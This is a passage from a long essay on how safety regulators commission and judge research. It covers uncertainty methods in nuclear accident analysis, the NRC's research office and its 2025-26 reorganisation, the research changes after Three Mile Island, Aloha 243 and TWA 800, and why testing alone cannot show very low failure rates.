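So the analysts can be 95 per cent confident that the highest of their 59 results is at least T, and therefore that it bounds 95 per cent of possible outcomes. With 58 runs, the confidence would be just under 95 per cent. The calculation works for any number of uncertain inputs, and the analysts don't need to know how the peak temperatures are distributed.

The highest of 59 results is usually a cautious estimate, since on average it lies at about the 98th percentile. An applicant willing to do more runs can use the second-highest result of 93, or the third-highest of 124, with the same confidence and usually a lower temperature. An applicant that needs to bound both the temperature and the oxidation of the cladding must do 93 runs and take the highest value of each.

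Zhang, Bayless and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting Rods Selection in Large Break LOCA Analysis with the RELAP5-3D Code*, call this approach, known as best estimate plus uncertainty, the "de-facto industry standard" for loss-of-coolant analysis. In their demonstration, they varied 11 inputs over 93 runs at each of seven points in the fuel cycle, 651 runs in all. They let reactor power vary between 98 and 102 per cent of its normal value, whereas Appendix K fixes it at 102. They also varied decay heat by up to 6 per cent above or below its expected value, and one measure of heat transfer to steam by up to 30 per cent in either direction.

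### "Sensitivity is not uncertainty"

In January 1989 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, endorsed CSAU as a guide for staff reviewing applications. Its letter, *Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) Methodology for Determination of Uncertainty* (1989), ends with comments by one member, the physicist Harold Lewis, who thought his colleagues had been too charitable.

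"Sensitivity is not uncertainty", Lewis wrote. Varying the inputs shows how strongly the answer depends on them, but it gives the answer's uncertainty only if the analysts already know how uncertain the inputs are. Developers had also "matured" their codes by comparing them with experiments, so agreement with those experiments was little guide to how wrong a code might be in other circumstances. Lewis wanted to know the chance that a real accident would be 100°F hotter than calculated, and he thought CSAU did little to help estimate it.

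His point about inputs is only partly fair, because the team took their ranges from measurements where they could. But they gave every value in a range the same probability by convention, and the final 95 per cent depends on that choice. His point about matured codes is harder to answer, because freezing a code stops developers from adjusting it during an evaluation but doesn't undo the adjustments they made beforehand. This problem had already appeared in the LOFT tests, where codes that agreed with Semiscale failed to predict the early quench.

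Wilks's formula doesn't solve this problem either. Its 95 per cent confidence applies to the results of one code with one set of input ranges. If the code leaves out an important process, all 59 runs leave it out.

The better defence of CSAU is that other people can check it. A reviewer can look up why the experts ranked a process low, or where a range came from, and dispute it. The demonstration also left a wide margin. The calculated temperature would have had to be more than 600°F too low for the plant to exceed the limit, so the regulator didn't need a precise answer to Lewis's question. If a utility uses up that margin by raising power, and the plant's 95 per cent value comes close to 2,200°F, safety depends much more on whether the stated uncertainty is right.

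### An inherited heating rate

Licensing assumptions can also persist in the experiments. American utilities want to leave fuel in reactors longer. This would raise the burnup (the energy extracted from each tonne of uranium) from a limit of about 62 gigawatt-days to about 75. When heavily used fuel gets hot, it can break into fine fragments. If the cladding swells and bursts, the fragments can slide down inside the rod or spill into the reactor.

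Most of the evidence on this comes from tests at about 5°C per second, a rate carried over from early studies of brittle cladding. Armstrong and colleagues trace that rate through furnace experiments at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, to later tests at Studsvik in Sweden, Halden in Norway and Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

Heating at 5°C per second made sense for the early studies. Jensen, Armstrong and colleagues (2022) explain in *Combined TREAT-LOC and SATS LOCA Experiment Plan* that the licensing limits concerned the cladding, and that researchers assumed even split cladding would hold the fuel in. The pellets were therefore a low priority. That rate suited the stage when decay heat slowly warms the rods before water returns, which researchers considered hardest on the cladding. Engineers then designed furnaces to produce it.

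Later researchers had a good reason to keep the same test conditions, because this let them compare results, but it could not show them what happens under different conditions. For example, Idaho National Laboratory's *AFC Accomplishments* (2018) describes an Oak Ridge test that heated a fuel segment at 5°C per second from 300°C to 1,200°C, and compares it with an earlier Argonne test under the same conditions.

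In some large breaks, simulations predict that the pellets' stored heat will initially warm the cladding at about 100°C per second, while the centre of each pellet cools just as quickly. A furnace heating at 5°C per second keeps the whole pellet at nearly the same temperature. The difference could matter because heavily used fuel contains tiny pores full of gas, and the fuel around a pore fractures when the gas pressure becomes too great. As of 2022, nobody had tested heavily used fuel with the rapid heating, so it was unclear whether the older furnace tests understated or overstated fragmentation.

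The slow rate is realistic for some accidents. Jensen and colleagues compare two simulations of a large break in the same type of reactor, with the fuel at the same power before the break. In one, the cladding heated up at about 100°C per second. In the other, the remaining coolant first carried away the stored heat, and the cladding later warmed at about 5°C per second. Smaller breaks may not produce the fast stage.

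Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has applied the old tests to a problem they were not designed for. It concluded from them that fine fragmentation is limited to fuel above 55 gigawatt-days per tonne, and offered this as a basis for deciding which parts of a core need analysis. Almost all the data behind that threshold come from slow heating.

The Idaho and Oak Ridge laboratories planned to fill the gap with pairs of tests (Armstrong, Folsom and colleagues, 2022, *Consensus DOE Advanced Fuels Campaign TREAT/SATS Test Plan*). One test in each pair would repeat the traditional heating rate of 5°C per second, to connect the new data with the old, and the other would heat similar fuel much faster. Oak Ridge needed a new furnace with twelve lamps instead of four to reach about 50°C per second. Idaho would use a test reactor, which can heat the fuel from within. In 2023, Idaho ran the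 first American test of this kind in more than 35 years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2023).

Some reviewers of the plan had wanted to concentrate on the traditional rate. The industry was working on a different licensing strategy, under which fragmentation in a large break would no longer be the main concern. The researchers expected to redesign much of the programme around smaller breaks if that strategy succeeded.

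## How the US nuclear regulator commissions its own research

The NRC has its own research office so that it doesn't have to rely entirely on applicants, or on the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, to find out whether a reactor is safe. For example, it has to judge evidence on heavily used fuel from both the department's laboratories and the nuclear industry.

### Why Congress created the office

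The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran into trouble early on with its double role as promoter and regulator. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor planned for a site near Detroit. In 1956 the AEC's chairman told Congress he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although his agency was still reviewing whether to allow construction. The outside experts of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The AEC granted the permit anyway. After the plant reached full power, a fault in the sodium circulation melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

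In 1974 an Act of Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the promotion of nuclear power to another new agency, which later became part of the Energy Department. The same Act set up the NRC's Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. Under *42 USC 5845* (OpenJurist), the office recommends, carries out or contracts for research that the commission considers necessary for licensing and related regulation. Other federal agencies must supply research services when the NRC asks and pays for them.

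Members of Congress who negotiated the final text wanted the NRC to have "an independent capability" for developing and analysing technical information. But Congress barred the new agency from building its own research facilities and directed it to use the national laboratories, which belonged to the promotional side of the old AEC. The NRC's independence has therefore depended on choosing the questions and interpreting the results, not on owning the equipment. *A Strong and Viable Technical Service Organization to Meet Current and Future Regulatory Challenges* (West, Thomas and Iyengar, 2014) makes this point about joint projects, in which the NRC may share costs and data with the Energy Department or the industry's research institute but evaluates the data and makes the regulatory decision itself.

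In confirmatory research, a regulator independently checks an applicant's safety claims. Plant owners are responsible for safety and must do the research needed to demonstrate it. When the industry's work doesn't fully cover a problem, the NRC's researchers try to confirm or refute the industry's position. The industry and the Energy Department are responsible for designing better reactors. Congress departed slightly from this division in 1977, when it told the NRC to plan projects for developing new or improved safety systems.

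### From a request to a result

The research office starts work only with the consent of the commissioners or of the office that needs the answer. West and colleagues, who worked there, describe three levels of request: informal assistance, research assistance and user need. The level depends on the scope of the job and the staff time and money it requires. Managers on both sides agree on the scope, milestones and final product before the work begins. The research office may then use its own staff or pay a national laboratory, a university or a contractor to do the work.

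A user need request from 2015 concerned floods at nuclear plants. The NRC's guidance on assessing flood hazards relied on methods that its staff considered dated and in some cases overly cautious. NRC's *FY2021-23 Planned Research Activities* (2021) describes a three-phase response. Researchers first wrote technical reports on how to estimate the probability of floods of different sizes, and had published more than ten by the end of the 2020 fiscal year. They then tried the methods in three pilot studies. The last phase was to turn the results into guidance, with a draft for public comment planned for 2023. Before the guidance was finished, the researchers also trained licensing staff in flood-modelling software and helped them review the flood reassessments that plants submitted after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

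Colleagues inside the research office review each product before the requesting office sees it. The requesting office then checks that the product meets its need. The ACRS usually reviews major products, and the research office also looks for outside reviewers and invites public comment on its most significant work.

In March 2025 the ACRS also reported on the programme as a whole, covering 11 projects. It recommended, among other things, that the office update and consolidate its guidance on how much radioactive material an accident could release, especially from reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Tappert (2025) replied for the research office in *Triennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program* that its staff would "thoughtfully reflect" on the advice when planning future work, but did not commit them to any particular change.

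### Chemicals in the sump

A longer investigation shows how confirmatory research can change what the industry has to prove. After a large pipe breaks, the emergency pumps eventually use up their stored water and start recirculating water from a sump at the bottom of the containment building. Insulation and other debris washed down by the accident can clog the sump's screens and deprive the pumps of water. The NRC's researchers studied whether chemical reactions in the water could make the clogging worse.

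West and colleagues describe the work in stages. The office began with small studies to see whether chemical effects were worth worrying about. The results suggested that they might be, so the NRC and the industry ran a joint programme to define the problem. After that programme made the concern clear, the NRC began a much larger one of its own to study what the effects meant for plants. The agency used the results to identify further questions that the industry had to answer through its own research, and to check how the findings should be applied to clogging.

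The research therefore changed the evidence that many plant owners needed, rather than deciding one application. West and colleagues call the sump work "confirmatory", which is a broad use of the word, because the NRC's researchers started by looking for a hazard rather than checking a number that an applicant had supplied. A regulator that only recalculated what applicants submitted could easily have missed the chemistry.

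### Why the NRC keeps its own codes

Much of the office's work involves computer codes instead of experiments. The best known is TRACE, whose name combines TRAC and RELAP, the codes that analysts compared with the LOFT tests. NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*, a guide to the office's branches in 2026, describes teams that develop codes and use them for independent analyses of current and new reactor designs. Together, the agency's codes model an accident from the first failure to its effects outside the plant.

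| Code | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| SAPHIRE | How likely different combinations of failures are |
| TRACE | The flow, pressure and temperature of the coolant |
| FAST | The behaviour of the fuel rods |
| MELCOR | The course of an accident that melts the core |
| MACCS | Health and economic effects of a release |

Rerunning the applicant's code would be cheaper and would catch a mistyped input, but any mistake in the code's physics would produce the same wrong answer twice. For example, NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, raised the thermal output of its reactor module from 160 to 250 megawatts and revised its method for analysing accidents other than the loss of coolant. According to NRC records of the ACRS's 2025 review, the revision kept key elements of the method the agency had already approved. This made the new version easier to review, but rerunning it would reproduce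 any weakness in those elements.

Maintaining a code also means that the agency keeps staff who know where such codes go wrong. Their expertise matters even when the industry does the experiments. In 1986 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, argued that the agency could order companies to do more safety research without losing its independence. To do this, the committee said, the agency should have access to the facilities and raw data, insist on peer review, and keep enough expertise to interpret the data and judge the industry's claims.

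A separate code is only partly independent. Large reactor experiments are so expensive that developers everywhere depend on many of the same ones, and two codes that match the same tests can fail to predict the same effect, much as neither the early codes nor the Semiscale rig showed the early quench. Agreement between TRACE and an applicant's code is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either code and a new experiment. Disagreement between the two codes may be more useful, since it gives the NRC's staff a specific question to ask the applicant.

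Reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal make this harder, because the agency's codes and data come mainly from work on water-cooled plants. In the 2021 fiscal year, the research office devoted 82 per cent of its resources to operating reactors and 8 per cent to advanced reactors.

### How far ahead should a regulator look?

The office also does what it calls forward-looking research, for decisions expected in the next few years, and long-term research, for those at least about five years away. West and colleagues say it does this because the industry doesn't always do enough research to anticipate safety problems. Their examples include running plants for more than 60 years, storing spent fuel for longer than planned, and the effect of climate change on the risks at nuclear sites.

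This work has always had to compete with requests from the licensing staff. The NRC reported in 2016 that those requests accounted for more than three-quarters of the office's activity and the commissioners' instructions for about a tenth, with a small amount of long-term research. Under this system the results are likely to be used, but research on a danger that nobody in the licensing offices has noticed is much less likely to be done.

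The National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986) contains the fullest criticism of the programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had asked for the study after its research budget nearly halved and while the country's large test facilities for existing reactor types were due to close. The chapter on management, *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, makes 23 recommendations. The council's committee thought that research done only to support existing or proposed rules would be too narrow, because the NRC also needed to "identify and anticipate the unexpected". The committee wanted the NRC to accept and publish results that challenged established views, whether they supported more regulation or less.

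The committee's most damaging evidence was that the research office had virtually no work under way on human factors, meaning how people operate and maintain plants, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. The committee also found that the office's annual long-range plan mostly described current projects. The focus on regulation did not guarantee that regulators used the research. The research and licensing offices exchanged the right memoranda but had little real discussion, and the letters meant to summarise research for licensing staff were either unread or not useful. The committee suggested that people from the two offices meet for an hour or two every week.

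The committee also concluded that the ACRS's annual reviews of the research programme had no apparent effect. It recommended relieving the ACRS of that duty and setting up a separate advisory group with members from universities and industry. The ACRS partly agreed. After the study, its members wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that their annual reports did not give the agency's chairman the advice he had requested on whether the research was heading in the right direction.

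The NRC accepted much of this. In 1988 its chairman told the Senate that the agency had created a Nuclear Safety Research Review Committee, written a five-year plan, and formed steering groups to bring other offices' needs into research planning. According to the NRC letter, staff were still considering fellowships, exchanges with the national laboratories and more university research, all of which would depend on resources.

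Nine years later, Callan (1997) replied more directly in *Nuclear Safety Research Review Committee (NSRRC)*. Callan, the NRC's senior staff official, agreed that the agency had struggled to explain the value of its research to Congress, but thought the 1986 report had left out part of the reason for the falling budget. Spending had risen quickly to pay for tests on emergency cooling and severe accidents, and the main programmes were finished by the mid-1980s. This is a fair correction about the budget, but it doesn't address the complaint about human factors, which concerned what the agency chose to study.

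Callan reported that the office had since aligned its research with the needs of the licensing and other offices. The new advisory committee had shrunk to seven members and hadn't assessed the overall research strategy since December 1990. He recommended giving its job to the ACRS, which the 1986 committee had wanted to relieve of that work. Later ACRS reviews of the need for the programme and its scope and balance followed guidance that the commissioners issued that year.

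### Executive Order 14300

In May 2025, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, set 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs, and reorganise to process applications faster. According to Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, the NRC must also weigh nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety.

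The ACRS then narrowed its work. According to a 2025 NRC document on its new scope, the committee will no longer review reactor safety research, or start reviews on its own initiative, unless the commissioners direct it to. The March 2025 review of 11 projects may therefore have been the last regular one. The change removes an outside check on which questions the research office studies and which it leaves out.

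In April 2026 the agency set out its largest reorganisation since 1987, which it aimed to complete by mid-summer. NRC's *Changes Ahead* describes a new Office of Advanced Reactors and groups for new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. The research office stays outside these groups and serves the whole agency. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* points out that the NRC can't abolish the research office, because Congress created it by statute, but that the commissioners can largely decide what it studies.

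The agency intends to use that freedom. Under the April notice, *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*, staff will rank research by its expected contribution to critical licensing and oversight projects. The agency will also "right-size" the programme and rely more on the Energy Department's work. The office is taking over technical training, so it may gain staff even if it does less research.

Ranking research this way favours questions that have already come up in an application. Greater use of the Energy Department's work is harder to assess. The NRC has relied on the department's laboratories since 1975, and duplicating a sound experiment wastes money. But when the NRC commissions a test, it chooses the conditions. If it uses a test that the department designed to help a reactor developer, it may get good data on the developer's question but no data on the question the NRC needs to answer.

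Supporters of the reforms say the United States has almost stopped building reactors. According to the executive order, the country authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Ho Nieh, who became the NRC's chairman in January 2026, told Power Magazine that the reorganisation would allow "more efficient and timely decision making" and help speed up the safe deployment of nuclear technology. Longstreth and colleagues also want faster licensing, and want the ACRS to concentrate on new and high-risk issues. But they warn that too much restructuring can slow an agency down, and that losing public confidence in the regulator could hurt the industry.

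Critics are mainly concerned that the NRC no longer makes its own decisions. In *How the NRC lost its independence*, Camacho (2026) reported that the NRC had lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year, that Trump had fired one commissioner, and that an Energy Department adviser sat on the committee steering the reforms. Under a separate order from February 2025, the White House reviews the agency's significant draft rules before the public sees them. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the agency under President Obama, said that an agency taking such instructions was not independent. Safety advocates also dispute the reforms' premise that overregulation caused the shortage of new plants. They blame other factors, including cheap natural gas and a lack of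 finance. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the overhaul an experiment to test the overregulation theory.

The sharpest dispute is over reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already approved for its own use. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators in September 2025 that a department official had talked in a meeting about the NRC "rubber-stamping" such designs, and that he had objected. Another person familiar with the meeting said the official had only proposed that the two agencies do their reviews at the same time. Guidance from January 2026 allows NRC staff to observe the other departments' reviews and ask questions, which could shorten the NRC's own review later. Stephen Burns, another former chairman, welcomed the guidance but said the test would be whether the NRC still exercised its own judgement when one of those designs came up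 for a commercial licence.

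## Accidents that changed what was researched

Approval rules specify which failures applicants must analyse. Likely failures that the rules omit may get little research, as American regulators found after accidents at a nuclear plant in 1979 and on two airliners in 1988 and 1996. After each accident, the government paid for research that it could have commissioned earlier.

### Three Mile Island

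Early on 28 March 1979, equipment faults at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, raised the pressure of the cooling water. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. This caused a loss-of-coolant accident, but through a much smaller opening than the broken main pipe that licensing had focused on. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

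The valve was at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure by keeping steam above water, so the leak made water rise in the tank even while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators had learned to keep this level within limits and never to let the tank fill up. When the emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods.

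The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. If the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. The Commission estimated that steam turned 44 to 63 per cent of the zirconium in the cladding into weak oxide, when the licensing limit was 17 per cent at any point.

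The same reaction released hydrogen, which burned or exploded inside the containment building within ten hours. During licensing, the utility and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had agreed that hydrogen would not build up significantly for weeks after a large break.

### What researchers had planned to study

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's research concentrated on large breaks, which were the first subject of the nuclear tests at LOFT, the test reactor in Idaho. In the transcript of the NRC's *Subcommittee on Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1980), Kaufman, who presented the LOFT programme, said that in May 1979 the engineers had brought small-break tests forward by more than a year and a half. Without the accident, those tests would probably not have started until late 1980 at the earliest.

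The preference for large breaks arose because regulators asked what the worst possible equipment failure would be. Engineers assumed that a plant able to survive that failure could survive anything smaller. But a large break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, while a small one leaves people time to intervene and make mistakes.

Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, told the commission that his colleagues had assumed "the operator was a force for good". Because of this assumption, safety calculations that gave operators no credit seemed pessimistic, even though they left out any harm operators might do.

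Other licensing rules narrowed the analysis further, according to the President's Commission. Applicants had to analyse accidents that began with a single failure, but not accidents that began with two independent failures at once. The NRC also concentrated its design reviews on equipment labelled "safety-related". The relief valve lacked this label because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and the second valve lacked it because the relief valve was in front.

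In 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents. An industry association objected, partly because the instruments would cover accidents more severe than the design basis, the set of accidents a plant had to be designed to withstand to get a license. The requirement was still pending in 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island occurred. The control room there could not display the full range of core temperatures, which added to the confusion during the accident.

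### The Reactor Safety Study

Government-funded researchers had already identified small breaks as a serious danger. The Atomic Energy Commission had paid for the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published in final form in 1975. His team estimated how often different failures would occur and combined the estimates to find which accidents contributed most to the risk.

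The Reactor Safety Study's central estimate for a large pipe break was about one in 10,000 per reactor each year. For the smallest class of break, between half an inch and two inches across, it was about one in 1,000. By 1979 American plants had operated for more than 400 reactor-years, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one small break. Valves that stick open add to the chance of a similar leak. The Kemeny commission concluded from the study that an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" in that time.

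Rasmussen's team included human error in their study, but mostly errors such as forgetting a step or leaving a valve in the wrong position. They gave little attention to operators who misunderstood an accident and turned off equipment that was working. Still, anyone using the study to choose research would have given small breaks a higher priority.

The NRC didn't use the study systematically in its design reviews, partly because licensing didn't require probabilities. Applicants had to analyse each design basis accident, however rare, but could ignore a more likely sequence if it involved too many failures.

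The study's reputation had also suffered. A review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study understated the uncertainty in its figures. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and told staff not to rely on the overall estimate of risk. But the group also wanted the NRC to make better use of risk assessment (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). Six months before the accident, it told the NRC that neither the agency's research nor its regulation gave enough priority to small breaks and human error, although the study had shown that both mattered.

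### From large breaks to operators

LOFT's test programme changed quickly after the accident. OECD LOFT Project describes 25 further tests as a direct consequence, covering small breaks, milder disturbances and combinations of failures. By October 1980 the engineers had run four tests of operating disturbances and four small-break tests, two equivalent to a four-inch break and two to a one-inch break.

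Some of this work addressed questions on which the NRC had contradicted itself. On 5 April 1979 it told operators of reactors like the one at Three Mile Island to keep at least two main coolant pumps running once emergency injection began. On 26 July it told them to switch the pumps off. The pumps help cool the core while they run, but they can also push more water out through a break, leaving less in the reactor when they stop. In 1983, with international sponsorship, LOFT's engineers simulated a three-inch break twice, stopping the pumps early in one test and late in the other.

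In a later test, the engineers combined a 1.8-inch break with the failure of high-pressure injection and let the core become uncovered. When the cladding reached about 1,300°F, they released steam from the secondary side of the plant, which lowered the reactor's pressure enough for the accumulators to inject water. The engineers were studying both the accident and a way for operators to recover from it.

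Kaufman explained that the earlier research was of limited use to operators because a licensing analysis only has to set an outer limit on what might happen, while training requires knowing what will actually happen. When engineers used their computer codes to make realistic predictions, he said, the codes were "still wanting". An operator trained on a deliberately pessimistic calculation might not recognise a real accident.

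The LOFT programme also brought in psychologists and human factors specialists, who gave operators questionnaires and tried to judge how frustrating a display was. Kaufman admitted that they lacked good tools to measure this. A separate study for the NRC's inquiry examined how far control-room design, training and emergency procedures had caused the errors at Three Mile Island.

Severe accidents also became a research subject, because a commercial reactor had now had one. In LOFT's last experiment, in July 1985, researchers deliberately damaged fuel badly enough to release a substantial amount of radioactive material. Researchers used other test reactors to study how a core breaks up, and the NRC developed its MELCOR code.

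### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu when about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away behind the cockpit. A flight attendant was swept out and died. The pilots landed on Maui with everyone else alive. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than almost any other 737.

Pressurising the cabin on each flight stretches the fuselage slightly, and repeated stretching can start cracks in the metal. On early 737s, Boeing had joined overlapping skin panels with adhesive and rivets. Where the adhesive failed, the rivets carried more of the load, and small cracks grew from many rivet holes in the same row. These cracks can suddenly join together. Engineers call it widespread fatigue damage when the cracks are numerous and large enough that the structure no longer has its required strength.

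Boeing's tests before certification had included 150,000 pressure cycles on a large section of the fuselage, twice the intended number of flights. Boeing had also cut long slits in pressurised fuselages to show that reinforcing straps would turn a crack aside, and that the skin would then open in a flap and let the air out safely. These tests supported the assumption that skin damage would become obvious before it became catastrophic, so the special inspection programme for older 737s left out much of the skin.

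But the test section had sound adhesive and a single slit in otherwise undamaged metal. On the Aloha aircraft, a row of small cracks ahead of the tear had already weakened the metal that was supposed to stop it.

Later that year, Congress passed the Aviation Safety Research Act, which directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to study how design, maintenance, wear and fatigue affect an aircraft's life. The FAA set up a national research programme on ageing aircraft. Researchers at a centre run by Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico tested how reliably inspectors found cracks of known sizes. At its own technical centre in New Jersey, the FAA built a rig that applied flight loads to curved fuselage panels so engineers could watch small cracks grow and join.

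In 1998 the FAA began requiring manufacturers to show through full-scale fatigue tests that new designs would not develop widespread damage within their planned life. For existing fleets, a rule adopted in 2010 required manufacturers to set a limit, in flights or hours, beyond which the evidence no longer supported the maintenance programme. Airlines could not fly aircraft past that limit without new evidence and an approved extension.

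### TWA Flight 800

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had ignited. It could not be certain what ignited the vapour, but thought a short circuit outside the tank had probably sent excess voltage into the fuel gauge wiring.

Certification rules had treated fuel-tank vapour as always potentially flammable and required designers to keep out anything that could ignite it. Manufacturers therefore had no particular reason to find out how often the vapour could burn. On the 747, air-conditioning equipment under the centre tank heated the fuel. The NTSB named the certification concept, that eliminating ignition sources was enough to prevent explosions, as a contributing factor in the accident.

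The alternative was inerting, which means replacing enough of the oxygen above the fuel with nitrogen to keep the vapour from burning. The FAA had tested a liquid-nitrogen system on a DC-9 in the early 1970s, and some military aircraft used inerting, but the equipment seemed too heavy and expensive for airliners. Industry advisory groups reached broadly the same conclusion in 1998 and 2001.

One problem was deciding how far to reduce the oxygen in the tank. Military designers commonly aimed for no more than 9 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in ordinary air, because their tanks might be hit by incendiary ammunition. An airliner mainly needs protection from sparks and hot surfaces. FAA researchers put a fuel tank in a chamber that reproduced the low pressure of high altitude, varied the oxygen and tried to ignite the vapour. They found that about 12 per cent was low enough from sea level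 to 10,000 feet, with the safe level rising to about 14.5 per cent at 40,000 feet.

This made a simpler system practical, with much less equipment than a 9 per cent target would have required. Air from the engines passes through bundles of hollow fibres, whose walls let oxygen escape faster than nitrogen. Slower flow gives purer nitrogen but less of it. FAA engineers used the slow setting during climb and cruise to bring the oxygen well below the limit, then the fast setting during descent, when outside air enters the tank through its vents. The system needed no compressor of its own, and it could do without a full backup because designers still had to prevent ignition.

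In 2003 the FAA flew versions of the system on an Airbus A320 and on the 747 that NASA used to carry the space shuttle. The agency proposed a rule in 2005 and adopted it in July 2008. For the most exposed tanks, the rule generally limits flammable conditions to 3 per cent of operating time, averaged over a fleet, without requiring a particular device. It also required airlines to modify many existing passenger jets. The oxygen levels from the experiments became part of the rule's definition of an inert tank, and so part of the means of compliance.

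### Were the approval rules to blame?

The fuel-tank case fits this explanation best. Under the rule, engineers focused on ignition sources and neglected the question whose answer the rule assumed. Yet the FAA had known about inerting for decades and didn't act, in large part because of the cost to airlines. The experiments mattered because they lowered that cost.

Licensing also explains much of the concentration on large breaks, and explains it better than a shortage of research money does. In the transcript of NRC's *Subcommittee Meeting on Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1981), the chairman, Milton Plesset, said LOFT's share of the safety research budget had reached about 20 per cent and was crowding out more useful work. He partly blamed mismanagement. The government had bought an expensive machine to answer a licensing question, which left less money for other research. But the earlier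 neglect of small breaks was a choice, because LOFT's engineers could use the same reactor to study them as soon as their priorities changed.

Ignored operating experience is a better rival explanation. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators wrongly cut back the emergency injection there too. Nothing serious happened, because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and they closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns, but nobody sent new instructions to the plants. In its published account of the incident, the NRC didn't mention that the operators had interrupted the injection.

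Plants could have learned from the incident at Davis-Besse without any experiment, and a clear letter to the others might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Licensing may have made its warning easier to miss, because staff filed the incident under "valve malfunction", but poor communication and the manufacturer's reluctance to invite stricter rules would have been problems anyway.

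Better use of existing knowledge would probably also have saved the Aloha aircraft, although the certification tests had left a gap in knowledge about widespread cracking. The FAA had required new designs to tolerate cracks since 1978, and Boeing had warned airlines about the bonded joints. In 1987 the FAA made inspections compulsory for only some of the joints Boeing had listed, and not for the one that failed. A passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but told nobody. The NTSB mainly blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage.

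Approval requirements had also prevented worse harm. In *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Kemeny commission, disagreed with the commission's emphasis on people over equipment. He pointed out that the plant's layers of protection had worked better than expected, and argued that even a meltdown would not have breached the containment. Regulators had insisted on the containment and on the emergency pumps, which could have saved the core.

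Operators remain the hardest case to explain. Engineers can repeat a pipe break of a known size, but people under stress vary and may behave differently in a test. The group that reviewed LOFT in 1981 considered research on plant operation important but doubted that LOFT was the best place for it. The group thought recorders on working plants would give better data on ordinary disturbances.

After the accident, the NRC asked the offices that used its research to list their long-term objectives. *Long-Range Research Plans* (Denton, 1979) was the reply from the office that licensed reactors. The new programme therefore still depended heavily on what licensing staff thought to ask for, which may help explain why it included so little work on human factors by 1986.

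## Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

The most direct evidence that a system is safe is a long record of use without failures. But the fewer failures a rule allows, the longer that record has to be. For aircraft software and driverless cars, this can mean centuries of testing, which is one reason regulators also look at how engineers designed and built a system.

### The 3/r rule

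Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ. To rule out a rate of r or higher with 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that a system with a rate of r would get through it by luck only one time in 20:

e⁻ʳᵗ = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r.

The same rule applies to miles driven or to the number of times an emergency system has to respond. If the system fails once during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7/r.

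For airliners, the most commonly quoted limit on catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years on one machine, or about 340 years on a thousand machines running day and night. The limit is not absurd, because even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

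American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers.

Both examples assume a constant failure rate, so strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count. They also assume that failures are independent, so ten machines that receive identical inputs provide no more evidence than one. Finally, the test conditions have to match real use, since millions of miles on dry, open roads would reveal little about icy city streets.

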